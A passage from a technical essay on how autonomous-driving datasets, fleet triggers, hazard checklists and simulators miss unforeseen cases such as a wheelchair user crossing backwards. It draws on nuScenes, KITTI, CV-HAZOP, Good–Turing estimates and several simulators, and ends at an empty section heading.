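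The same thing happened with pedestrian detectors. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2021) compared the specialized designs that led the usual benchmarks with a general object detector. When the detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on another, the general one did much better. The researchers argue that designers had tuned the specialized detectors to the benchmarks, for instance by choosing box shapes that suited the pedestrians in them. They also found that training first on varied web images, with many pedestrians in each, improved results on other datasets. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on its own recordings alone to choose between a detector tuned to them and a more general one.

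## What collectors leave out, and audits that look for it

The people who relabelled KITTI knew which classes to search for, and those who photographed objects for ObjectNet had instructions about rooms and camera angles. An unforeseen case is a kind of situation that no collector, annotator or test designer had in mind, so nobody can write such instructions for it. It can drop out of a dataset at any stage, from planning the drives to choosing which scores to report.

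### From the drive to the leaderboard

Collectors first choose where and when to drive. The nuScenes team collected its data over six months, in sun, rain and clouds. It picked scenes from 15 hours of driving that covered 242 kilometres at an average of 16 km/h. This is slow city traffic, and recording fast country roads or snowstorms would have required a different plan.

Weather and place also affect what people wear. Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently left out rain and construction zones, and so contained few yellow raincoats or high-visibility vests.

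*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) documents more material that was removed after the drives. The nuScenes team cut the top 300 of 1,200 pixel rows from every camera image because that part is generally irrelevant to driving. It also discarded whole scenes if the camera and lidar frames did not line up well enough in time. For nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 labelled images, the team reviewed the 1,000 images with the largest pedestrian boxes and removed about 50 to protect the privacy of the people in them, who were among those closest to the car.

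Annotation removes more, because an object needs at least one lidar or radar point to get a box. Fong and colleagues justify this rule by saying that objects without any such point were probably hidden or far away. The lidar's 32 beams cover 40 degrees vertically, so neighbouring beams are about 1.3 degrees apart if evenly spaced. At 70 metres, the limit of the lidar's range, they are about 1.6 metres apart. An adult there may reflect only one beam, and a child can stand between two. If the radar doesn't detect the child either, the child gets no box. The child may get one in later frames as the car approaches, so the rule matters most when a car has to react from a distance.

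The rule also keeps some objects that have lidar or radar points but are invisible to the cameras. Fong and colleagues warn that this unfairly penalizes camera-only detectors.

The category list can exclude objects that the collectors deliberately sought. Caesar and colleagues looked for scenes with ambulances and animals, but their detection task excludes both, along with police vehicles and debris. A detector therefore gets no credit for finding an ambulance or an animal, even in a scene that was kept because it contained one.

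The test designer decides which parts of the data to score separately. KITTI's leaderboard lists results by class and difficulty, but according to Fong and colleagues, most researchers compare only results for cars at medium difficulty. The nuScenes leaderboard combines all ten classes into one main score. Its designers left results by distance and other properties out of the default view to reduce complexity.

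The choice of subset can change a score greatly. PointPillars had an average precision of only 1% for bicycles on nuScenes. When Caesar and colleagues counted only bicycles on roads and sidewalks, it rose to 30%, probably because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and partly hidden. A weakness stays hidden in the average unless someone thinks of the relevant comparison, which in this case was by location.

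### Triggers for fleet recordings

A manufacturer with a large fleet cannot store everything its cars record, so software in the car applies triggers, tests that determine whether to save a recording. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) distinguishes three types of trigger that work on the data stream alone. A rule-based trigger applies a condition to a raw signal, for example an acceleration threshold that indicates a crash. A semantic trigger looks for something people can name, such as a particular object. An error-based trigger activates when observed behavior differs from expected behavior.

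Tesla has used several of these methods. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes more than 200 triggers that Tesla's engineers developed over four months. Some responded when two cameras disagreed, or when a camera disagreed with the radar. Others looked for known situations, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top. The engineers also ran a new network in "shadow mode", in which it operated in customers' cars without controlling them, and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behavior. The newsletter Dynamically Typed counts 221 triggers and suggests adding another for inactive traffic lights on the back of a moving truck.

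Someone has to think of a truck carrying traffic lights before they can write a trigger to collect examples of it. Newer tools make triggers easier to write. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes that validation engineers and data analysts describe the data they need in ordinary language, which a language model turns into a trigger. More people can then request data, but the fleet still collects only what someone requests.

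Triggers based on disagreement can save recordings of objects that no engineer foresaw, such as one that the network missed but the driver braked for. But these triggers fail when everything in the comparison makes the same mistake, or when the mistake has no immediate consequence. Two networks trained on labels that omit wheelchair users may both miss someone in a wheelchair on the sidewalk, and the driver has no reason to brake.

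*A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) proposes filtering data on the vehicle itself, using criteria such as novelty, uncertainty or how critical a situation is. Removing "irrelevant" data early saves storage and bandwidth, but the loss is permanent, so nobody can return to the deleted recordings when ideas about relevance change.

### What raw recordings can still contain

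A dataset can contain cases its makers didn't imagine, because a camera records whatever passes in front of it. But an unforeseen case often lacks a label, category or search query that would make it count in training and testing.

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes an example from Tesla. Engineers noticed that the boxes around stop signs flickered when leaves partly covered the signs, which showed that the system had trouble with them. They trained a model to detect such signs using images they already had, then sent it to the fleet to collect similar images and received tens of thousands. The existing dataset had already contained some partly hidden stop signs, and the cars had presumably been passing many more.

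Recordings from new places can also reveal a gap in a category list. WildDash, a test set of dashcam images from around the world released in 2018, uses categories based on those of Cityscapes, which suited German cities. Cityscapes had no category for auto rickshaws, so WildDash labels them "motorcycle". Rickshaws therefore count in the score, but a system gets no credit for distinguishing them from motorcycles.

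Random sampling gives unforeseen cases a better chance of getting into a dataset. Fong and colleagues report that the nuImages team chose about 75% of the images because a detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes and difficult conditions. The team drew the other 25%, about 23,000 images, uniformly at random. If these images were independent, an object that appears in one image in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of being in the uniform sample, and an object that appears in one in 100,000 would have about a 21% chance. The images come from fewer than 500 drives, so the real chances are probably lower. Someone also has to notice the object, and annotators working from a fixed list of categories may leave it unmarked or give it the nearest available label.

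### A wheelchair moving backwards

Even when developers know about a gap, they may collect the wrong data to fill it. In *We Count*, a talk on disability and machine learning, Treviranus describes a 2015 test of models that guided automated vehicles through intersections. Treviranus presented the models with a friend who crosses by pushing her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model would have driven on and run her over.

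The developers asked Treviranus to come back after they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. In the second test, the models still drove on, this time "with greater confidence". According to Treviranus, the new data had made the models predict more confidently that people in wheelchairs move forward.

Suppose a model estimates the share of wheelchair users who move backwards by adding one imaginary backward case and one imaginary forward case to the real ones, a common way to avoid an estimate of exactly zero. If everyone recorded moves forward, the estimate is 1 in 10 after eight people and 1 in 1,000 after 998. The model's score on held-out recordings from the same collection would improve, since everyone in them moves forward too. The developers had treated the problem as a lack of wheelchairs and missed the lack of backward movement in the recordings.

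The case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Treviranus gives no figures and does not name the models or their developers, so others cannot repeat the test. Treviranus's earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), describes a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards with his feet, faster than most pedestrians. The article does not mention a test, and the later talk calls the friend "her". *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the American disability rights organisation DREDF, retells the test and calls such evidence anecdotal. It adds that the system failed to recognize the friend as a person, which Treviranus's own account does not say. The difference matters because Treviranus's explanation is about predicting movement, not recognition.

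According to the 2017 article, such cases can also disappear during data cleaning. Analysts often remove outliers, which they assume to be noise. A correct recording of someone who moves unusually can look like an error and be removed too.

### Guide words

Safety engineers use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which originated in the chemical industry, to find problems that have not yet occurred. Experts divide a system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then apply guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to every parameter and ask what the resulting deviation would mean.

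In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied this method to computer vision. They modelled vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, interacts with objects, and reaches a camera, and an algorithm then processes the camera's data. They divided this model into seven parts with 52 parameters, and applied 17 guide words to each parameter, which gave 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers covered each part, and they compared and discussed their results. The work took a year and produced 947 entries, more than the 884 combinations because one combination can have several meanings. The table shows four of the entries in simplified form.

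| Part and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object, texture | No | The surface is uniform | The algorithm cannot match points between images |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
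| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear in the dark |

Zendel and colleagues then used the list to audit datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points in images from two cameras. Six experts judged 552 entries inapplicable to this task and 106 impossible to verify from the images alone. This left 289 relevant hazards, which they looked for in three public datasets. They found 76 (26%) in 194 image pairs from KITTI, and 57 and 34 in two versions of Middlebury, a smaller indoor dataset. Most of the hazards they found involved overexposure, underexposure, uniform surfaces or hidden objects. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor.

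To check whether the hazards mattered, the team ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted the pixels whose match was off by more than two pixels. For every algorithm on every dataset, error rates were higher in the marked areas than in the whole image, by 5% to 123%. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rates as the whole image, so the higher errors did not come simply from scoring smaller areas.

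The KITTI results were erratic because the reference data was less complete where the algorithms were most likely to fail, a problem closely related to circularity. KITTI's reference distances come from a laser scanner, and many of the hazards, such as reflections and very dark materials, also interfere with the laser. Reference data covered 45.7% of the pixels overall but only 37.4% in the marked areas.

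Zendel and colleagues showed that experts using the checklist can find difficult places in images. They did not compare these experts with others working without it, so the experiment does not show how much the guide words contributed. According to the team, the combinations inspired interpretations that would have been hard to find otherwise.

### From a checklist to a test set

In 2017, Zendel and others published a version of the list for stereo vision that emphasized negative test cases, in which a system should recognize that it cannot give a reliable answer. The WildDash team then used the original list to build a new test set. They adapted the entries to labeling every pixel with a category and left out most effects that occur over time, because the task uses single images. They grouped the rest into ten clusters, including blur, windscreen effects, and particles such as rain or snow.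 They selected 141 ordinary and 15 negative test images for the hidden benchmark from online dashcam videos that showed at least one hazard. They rated every cluster as absent, low or high for each image, so that developers can see which hazards lower a system's score.

Negative cases are hard to score. An upside-down street scene is outside the task, but a system might still label the road and sky correctly. WildDash accepts either a correct label or the answer "invalid" in such cases.

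Recent work on dataset safety relies more on explicit requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues describe requirements for the number of distinct objects, such as traffic signs, and for the amount of data from each country, type of weather and time of day. They treat collection as the optimization problem of covering the required conditions in as few kilometres as possible. This saves money but also cuts the extra driving in which a car might have encountered something nobody required. Their framework partly compensates with a "data flywheel", in which developers find wrong predictions and labels from systems in use, correct them and retrain the model.

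### Do guide words go beyond the experts' imagination?

The guide-word method still depends on the experts' imagination. Zendel and colleagues describe a guide word as a short expression that helps "trigger the imagination". Applying "reverse" to a wheelchair user's direction of travel leads to Treviranus's case, but only if someone has already thought of wheelchair users and listed direction of travel as a parameter. If no expert can think of a meaning for a combination, the team records it as meaningless and could miss a real hazard. The method is better at revealing gaps in a list of known factors than at adding factors nobody thought of, even where a standard requires a hazard analysis. Zendel and colleagues do not consider their list final and plan to add lessons from systems in operation.

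Comparing the results of several experts gives a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one expert finds 200 hazards, another finds 150, and 120 appear on both lists. The second expert found 60% of the first expert's hazards. If the two worked independently and all hazards were equally easy to find, the second expert's 150 would also be about 60% of the total, so the total would be about 250. Together they listed 230, so about 20 are missing. But experts with the same training tend to find the same hazards and overlook the same ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

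### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is a way to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a fleet records 10,000 independent encounters with unusual objects, and twelve kinds occur exactly once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

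To see why, we can remove one encounter at a time and check whether the other 9,999 include the same kind. They do for all but the twelve encounters whose kind appeared only once, so 0.12% of the encounters would have been new if they had come last. If pᵢ is the probability of kind i and n is the number of encounters, the expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. This is exactly the probability that an encounter is of a kind absent from n − 1 earlier ones.

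The estimate does not require a list of the missing kinds or an assumption about how many exist. It is imprecise when the count is small. With a count of 12, for example, chance variation makes anything from about 0.06% to 0.21% plausible. The estimate gives the chance of meeting a new kind, but not how dangerous that kind would be.

A catch-all category makes the estimate misleading. If analysts put the twelve objects they saw only once into a category called "other", no category has exactly one encounter and the estimate falls to zero. Zero is correct in a sense, because the next strange object will also go into "other" and no new category will ever appear. But that object is just as likely to be unfamiliar as before. Conversely, if analysts describe all 10,000 encounters in so much detail that each is its own kind, the estimate is 100%. The estimate therefore depends on what analysts count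 as the same kind, so they should ask whether the detector needs to treat two objects differently.

Standard datasets are unsuitable for Good-Turing estimation, which uses the share of observations whose kind appears only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The nuScenes annotators used 23 fixed categories, none of which has just one label, so the estimate is zero. They also labelled two frames per second in 20-second scenes, so a single strange vehicle could receive 40 labels and look common. Analysts therefore have to count encounters instead of frames. They also need a random sample, because an estimate from recordings selected by triggers applies only to what those triggers select. One workable method would be to have people describe everything unusual in randomly chosen recordings in their own words, and sort the descriptions into kinds afterwards.

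### The heavy-tail argument

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare kinds of events are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of the total. If dangerous surprises on the road follow this pattern, finding and fixing them one by one may hardly improve safety.

Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two examples. In both, a car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles. One example has 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000. The last row of the table adds the number of kinds the developers should expect to see exactly once.

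| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing all those seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |

In the second example, the developers fix about 1,000 problems and the car is only 1% better. The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two cases from the test log. If about 990 kinds of surprise appear only once each in a billion miles, the estimated rate is one new kind about every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. If almost every surprise in the log is a repeat, the remaining tail is probably light.

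The usual reply is that fleets keep collecting data. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, while Waymo was using a model to search more than 100 million driverless miles for poor driving. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how often each occurs. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles, 9 billion miles would reveal practically all of them. With Koopman's 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the same mileage would reveal about 9%, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises only from 1 million to about 1.09 million miles. Increasing that distance tenfold would require about 230 billion miles of data.

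These figures are based on the assumption that each kind of surprise is unrelated to the others, which is too pessimistic if one fix covers many kinds. For example, a car that stops for any solid object in its path does not need separate training for each kind of furniture that might fall off a truck. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but adds that cars also need a way to detect when they face something new.

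The figures are too optimistic in other respects, because they assume that every fix works and that the world stays the same, and Koopman doubts both. He also points out that a surprise can involve only familiar objects. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign, the car should stop and then continue when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding a portable stop sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Collecting more examples of pedestrians, poles and stop signs separately does not teach a car this difference.

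Koopman thinks the industry needs to catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not all of them, and that this is easily a decade away. He sees companies' use of remote human assistants as an admission that they still need help. Whether he is right about the timing depends on how common rare cases are, taken together, and developers can estimate that from their logs only for surprises that someone noticed. If a car passes close to a person it never detected, and nobody brakes or complains, the developers count those miles as free of surprises.

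## Simulators and scenario libraries built from recorded driving

In Koopman's second example, which assumes 100,000 kinds of surprise, a fleet would have to drive more than a hundred billion miles to encounter most of them. A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation as often as engineers like and simulate people in the road without endangering anyone. But many driving simulators take their streets, traffic or images from recordings, sometimes the same recordings used to train the perception component.

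### Log replay

In log replay, the simulator moves the tested car along its planned path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The first version of NAVSIM works this way, so any road user missing from its labels is also missing from the simulation.

The other drivers in a recording were also reacting to the human driver, not to the tested car. If the tested car brakes where the human did not, the car behind continues as recorded and hits it. NAVSIM therefore counts only collisions that the tested car causes.

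NAVSIM v2 lets other vehicles react by means of a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. It sets each vehicle's acceleration to

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap, s*, grows with the vehicle's speed and with how fast the gap is closing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these vehicles strictly follow the centre line of their lane, so none of them swerves or cuts in. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

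Reactive traffic may matter little for comparing planners. *NAVSIM* compared its scores with those from a longer simulation, and the correlation hardly changed when that simulation used reactive vehicles instead of replayed ones.

### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

A log contains no images from positions off the car's recorded path, but reconstructing the scene can supply them. One method, the neural radiance field (NeRF), trains a network to return a color and a density for every point in the scene. To draw an image, the program follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colors along it, giving little weight to points behind dense ones. Training adjusts the network until its images match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting, a newer method, represents the scene as many soft, semi-transparent blobs and draws images faster than NeRF.

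Moving objects need extra information, which NeuRAD, the leading method for driving scenes in early 2024, takes from the dataset's three-dimensional boxes. It uses the boxes to separate road users from the background and treats each road user as a rigid object, which suits cars better than pedestrians. Without a box, a moving person has no separate model and is blended into the background. A missing label can therefore also distort or erase that person in the simulated images.

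Simulators built from recorded driving tend to leave out difficult recordings. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) excluded night scenes and heavy rain because no reconstruction method for driving could then handle lens flare and water spray. For NAVSIM v2, Cao and colleagues first removed scenes with flares or water droplets on the camera, then scenes whose reconstructions looked poor. Detectors are also likely to struggle in such conditions.

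Reconstructing a scene for NAVSIM v2 took one to two hours. Poh and colleagues point out that the artificial views exist only for the released test scenes, so testing on unfamiliar streets would require new views.

Engineers can also insert road users who were not in the recording. *Apollo World* (2026) warns that inserted objects may not match the look of the scene. The available objects also limit what engineers can test. *DecoupleGS* (2026) describes a simulator that removes the road users from 25 short recordings and adds traffic from a set of 20 vehicle models, including sedans, SUVs and large commercial vehicles. Tests with this set can vary the traffic in many ways but cannot add pedestrians.

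### Learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, generates images from what it learned in training instead of from a stored copy of one place. The system in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) starts from a camera image, a text prompt that sets conditions such as weather and time of day, and a simplified map with lanes and a box for each road user. It generates about half a second of video, the planner being tested decides where to drive, and the system generates the next half second based on that decision.

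Such models usually learn from recordings of human driving. They estimate p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a, in the notation of *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026). The estimate is reliable only for actions that human drivers took in similar situations. If a planner steers toward the kerb at speed, the model has hardly any data from which to predict what follows, although a test should reveal exactly this kind of mistake. Oefinger and colleagues call this lack of data the action-coverage gap.

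### Hand-built game engines

CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, draws its images with a game engine. Artists and engineers build the streets, vehicles and people by hand. Of the four kinds of simulator, this one depends least on a fleet's data because it needs no scene recordings or annotators.

A simulator built by hand, rather than from recorded driving, contains only what its designers have modeled. If nobody has modeled a person in a wheelchair, no test can include one. If the designers also choose what to model from the dataset's list of categories, the simulator has the same omissions as the labels.

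The images also look artificial. *REAP* (2026), which introduces a simulator for automated parking, describes a noticeable visual gap between CARLA's models and real images. A detector that fails in CARLA may be failing because of this gap rather than the situation. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) used two driving models, which process both images and text, to judge 150 simulated and 150 real road images. The average scores were close, at 4.23 and 4.32. But the two sets contained different images, so the result does not show that a detector would find the same objects in a real scene and its simulated copy.

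### The same scene, real and rendered

Lindström and colleagues made that direct comparison for reconstructed scenes. They kept some nuScenes images out of the reconstruction and used NeuRAD to render the same views. In 111 scenes, they then ran models that had been trained on real images on both the real and the rendered views. The test views lay between views that NeuRAD had trained on, which is the easiest case for reconstruction.

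They also measured detection agreement, which shows whether a model reports the same objects in real and rendered images. They scored the detections from rendered images by treating those from real images as correct, then did the reverse and averaged the two results. FCOS3D, PETR and BEVFormer detect objects, and MapTRv2 draws maps.

| Model | Average precision, real images | Average precision, rendered images | Loss | Agreement |
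|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |

PETR and BEVFormer performed almost equally on real images, but BEVFormer led by 8.9 points on rendered ones. Comparing the two in this simulator would therefore have misled a developer about their relative performance on real images.

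To reduce the gap, Lindström and colleagues continued training the models on real images altered to look like NeRF output. FCOS3D's score on rendered images rose from 13.5 to 24.5, with no loss on real ones. PETR's rose from 20.2 to 26.1, but its score on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4. Such training can make a simulator more useful, but the smaller gap is no longer evidence that the rendered images are realistic, because the detector has learned to handle the simulator's flaws.

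Simulation is most useful when the car leaves its recorded path, but there are no real images from those positions for comparison. When the researchers moved the camera 2 metres sideways, BEVFormer's agreement with its detections on the original real images fell from 77.4 to 59.5, even after they adjusted for the shift. MapTRv2's average precision fell from 59.2 to 39.6. In one example, the shifted car should have straddled the edge of the road, but MapTRv2 still placed the car inside it.

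Either poor images or an unfamiliar position could cause such errors. Lindström and colleagues partly answered which by adding rendered views at many angles to MapTRv2's training data. When the training and test streets were different, the model's score for views at right angles to the recorded direction rose from 5.2 to 17.3. Its score on ordinary real images also rose slightly, from 26.6 to 27.5. So at least some of the errors that tests in a simulator built from recordings had exposed seem to have come from the original training data, in which cars rarely face sideways.

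Newer studies often compare plans as well as perception. Cao and colleagues ran Latent TransFuser on real and reconstructed versions of the same NAVSIM v2 scenes. With the reconstructions, its map accuracy fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. They conclude that the reconstructed images preserve the most important information for planning. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports even closer agreement for a learned simulator. When a planner received simulated instead of real images, the endpoint of its four-second path moved by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop stayed the same in 99.0% of frames.

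These figures are weaker evidence about perception than they seem. Planners can score well on NAVSIM without seeing current traffic, as the camera-replacement study showed, so a stable plan does not prove that the images show the traffic correctly. The 99.0% agreement also depends on how often the planner stops. If it stopped in 1% of frames, two independent series of decisions with that rate would agree about 98% of the time. Measuring agreement only on frames with a reason to stop would be more informative.

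### Checking one simulator against another

In an open-loop test, the planner plans once from recorded data, while in a closed-loop test each action changes the planner's next input, so small errors can build up. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies NAVSIM v1 as open-loop and Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop, with NAVSIM v2 in between. Closed-loop tests take longer, so researchers look for faster tests whose scores agree with closed-loop results.

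Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners both with their two-stage method and in nuPlan, a closed-loop traffic simulator. They used 244 recorded starting points and 4,164 artificial ones. The two-stage scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the nuPlan scores, compared with 0.83 for a one-stage test. The two-stage method ran each planner 13 times per scene on average, while nuPlan ran it 80 times.

In this experiment, however, the planners received the true positions of all road users, because nuPlan does not simulate cameras. The correlation therefore supports the scoring method but provides no evidence about the images. NAVSIM also takes its recordings from nuPlan, so a person missing from the labels is missing from both tests. The planners ranged from very simple rules to strong learned models, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among similar planners. Cao and colleagues say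 that they do not claim a correlation with performance on real roads.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM v1, which uses recorded driving, and Bench2Drive, which uses the CARLA simulator. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90, but with only eight planners, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. SafeDrive, a cautious planner, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalizes slow driving. NAVSIM's progress score correlated much more strongly with the Bench2Drive result (0.83) than its collision score did (0.45).

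This is stronger evidence than agreement between two tests that share labels, but it applies more to planner designs than to trained networks. Planners usually train on each benchmark's own data, so the network tested in CARLA is not the one tested on NAVSIM.

NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator, on 501 scenes of 20 seconds. Four planners ranked in the same order in both. A planner built from OmniDreams itself came first, followed by versions of a single NVIDIA model with four, two and one cameras. Any simulator with usable images might be expected to rank them this way. NVIDIA counted collisions and road departures only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path. It argues that NuRec is a good substitute for reality under this restriction, and concludes that OmniDreams is too. But neither this comparison nor those by Cao and Wang and their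 colleagues include results from real roads.

### Events the fleet never recorded

Developers of learned simulators say their models can go beyond the fleet's experience. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) argues that most simulation models in the industry have limited experience because they are trained from scratch on only the road data their developers collect. Waymo's own model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that was trained on an extremely large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this lets it explore situations that its fleet never observed directly. The model produces both camera and lidar data.

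The Decoder lists elephants on the road, tornadoes and flooded streets among the examples. TTNews reports that the system can also turn dashcam footage into simulations. The British company Wayve has a similar model, GAIA-2 (2025), which, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, lets developers control the weather, other road users, the car's own motion and the camera arrangement.

Two strong arguments support such models. First, videos from elsewhere can contain inputs that the fleet's recordings could never have produced, so the model can reduce a distribution gap that reweighting those recordings would leave unchanged. Second, the designer of a simulated scene decides what is in it, so a test can count a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian even if the dataset's annotators never did. A failure is useful even when the images are imperfect, because engineers can look at the scene and judge whether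 a detector should have handled it.

But a text prompt, like a fleet trigger, produces only what a person thought to request, so someone has to ask for the elephant. Developers could instead let the model generate street scenes at random and look through them for surprises. Those scenes would tend to resemble what was common in its training videos, and someone would still have to notice any unforeseen case.

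It is also hard to show that a generated event is correct. The usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet distance, compares a set of generated images or videos with a set of real ones. A network reduces each image or video to a list of numbers, and the distance d between the two sets is given by

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of these lists, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is small when the generated set resembles the recorded one overall. If the recordings contain no elephants, adding realistic elephants will tend to make the score worse.

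The simulator in *WorldOcc* (2026) predicts which parts of the space around a car are occupied, and it had the best Fréchet distance of the methods compared. The paper attributes this to the simulator preserving the recorded scene by construction, while learned generators trade some fidelity for diversity.

In another check, NVIDIA ran the detector BEVFormer on OmniDreams videos to see whether vehicles appeared where the map had placed them. This works for ordinary cars, but a detector that has no category for elephants, or has learned to ignore wheelchairs, cannot confirm that the simulator has drawn those objects properly.

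A simulated world must also respond correctly to the tested car. Oefinger and colleagues tested this with two open models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, on 400 nuScenes clips. They commanded a manoeuvre, such as a left curve, and used a separate network to work out from the generated video what the car had done. Vista's videos looked more realistic, with a lower Fréchet distance (151.3 against 159.4). But Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips and Vista in 33%; guessing would give 12.5%. Epona's average error stayed within half a lane's width for 3.2 seconds, and Vista's for 1.6.

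Two models are too few to show how often realism and responsiveness diverge. However, both were poor at starting and stopping, which matters for pedestrian tests because a test of emergency braking has to end with a stop.

Oefinger and colleagues propose a series of requirements that a simulator should meet before its results count as safety evidence. Its images must be coherent, and its world must respond to the car's actions. Developers must declare the conditions and the length of time for which it is valid, and it must reject inputs outside them. Developers must also be able to tell the simulator's failures from the planner's, and show that good results in simulation predict good results in reality. Little research so far addresses such questions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) surveyed 200 papers on world models and found that 51 listed evaluation as a contribution, including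 18 dedicated benchmarks.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet for events that nobody has recorded, because there are no real outcomes to compare with. In NVIDIA's work on unusual objects, painting an animal or a large object into the first image often led to visual errors, because the simulator's map had no box for it. NVIDIA therefore trained a version with some boxes randomly removed, so that the model learned to infer an object's motion from the preceding images. NVIDIA shows example pictures of the results and calls the motion plausible, but gives no score for them.

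Motion that looks plausible may be wrong in the cases that matter most. Treviranus's friend crosses the street by pushing her wheelchair backwards. If a world model has only seen wheelchairs move forwards, it may turn her around or reverse her direction, and the video would look more natural to most viewers than a correct one. Waymo's lidar output raises a similar problem because ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements, so the model presumably has to infer an elephant's laser reflections from recordings of other objects.

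### A cut-in described by two numbers

Scenario libraries usually store situations in a more compact form than video. Take a cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the tested car's lane. Let g be the gap between the cars at that moment and Δ the speed at which it is closing. The other car keeps its speed. The tested car takes τ seconds to detect it and start braking, then slows down at a rate of b. It avoids a collision if

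g > Δτ + Δ²/(2b)

With τ = 1 second and b = 6 metres per second squared, a closing speed of 5 metres per second requires a gap of more than 7.1 metres, and a closing speed of 10 metres per second requires 18.3 metres. If the perception component takes another half second to report the car, τ rises to 1.5 seconds and the gap required at 10 metres per second rises to 23.3 metres.

Suppose engineers find 1,000 cut-ins in a fleet's recordings, fit a distribution to their gaps and closing speeds, and draw a million new combinations from it. These samples help them find where the tested car's system begins to fail. If one cut-in in 10,000 is too close for the car to avoid a collision, the recordings have only about a 10% chance of containing one, but the million samples will contain about 100.

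All million samples nevertheless show one car moving smoothly over from the next lane. None shows a motorcycle passing between two lanes of traffic, a car that starts to change lanes and turns back, or a trailer that swings across the line. Engineers can add a parameter for the vehicle's width or the shape of its path, but only after deciding that these features matter. A Good–Turing estimate from these samples would be zero, as with a catch-all category, and would not measure how likely unseen kinds of events are on the road.

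The fitted ranges also depend on perception. A program finds cut-ins by searching the recordings for labelled or detected vehicles that cross a lane line, so the library omits cut-ins by vehicles that were neither labelled nor detected. Position errors also carry over into the library. The boxes around fast vehicles in Argoverse 2 tend to lie too far forward. If such a box is 2 metres too far forward, the library records a dangerous 6-metre gap at a closing speed of 5 metres per second as a safe 8-metre gap.

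A system can pass a cut-in test without detecting the other car. Löwens and colleagues ran the planner on memories instead of camera images, and it completed all five of Bench2Drive's highway cut-in routes because it had learned to slow down before the merge every time.

### Where the situations in a library come from

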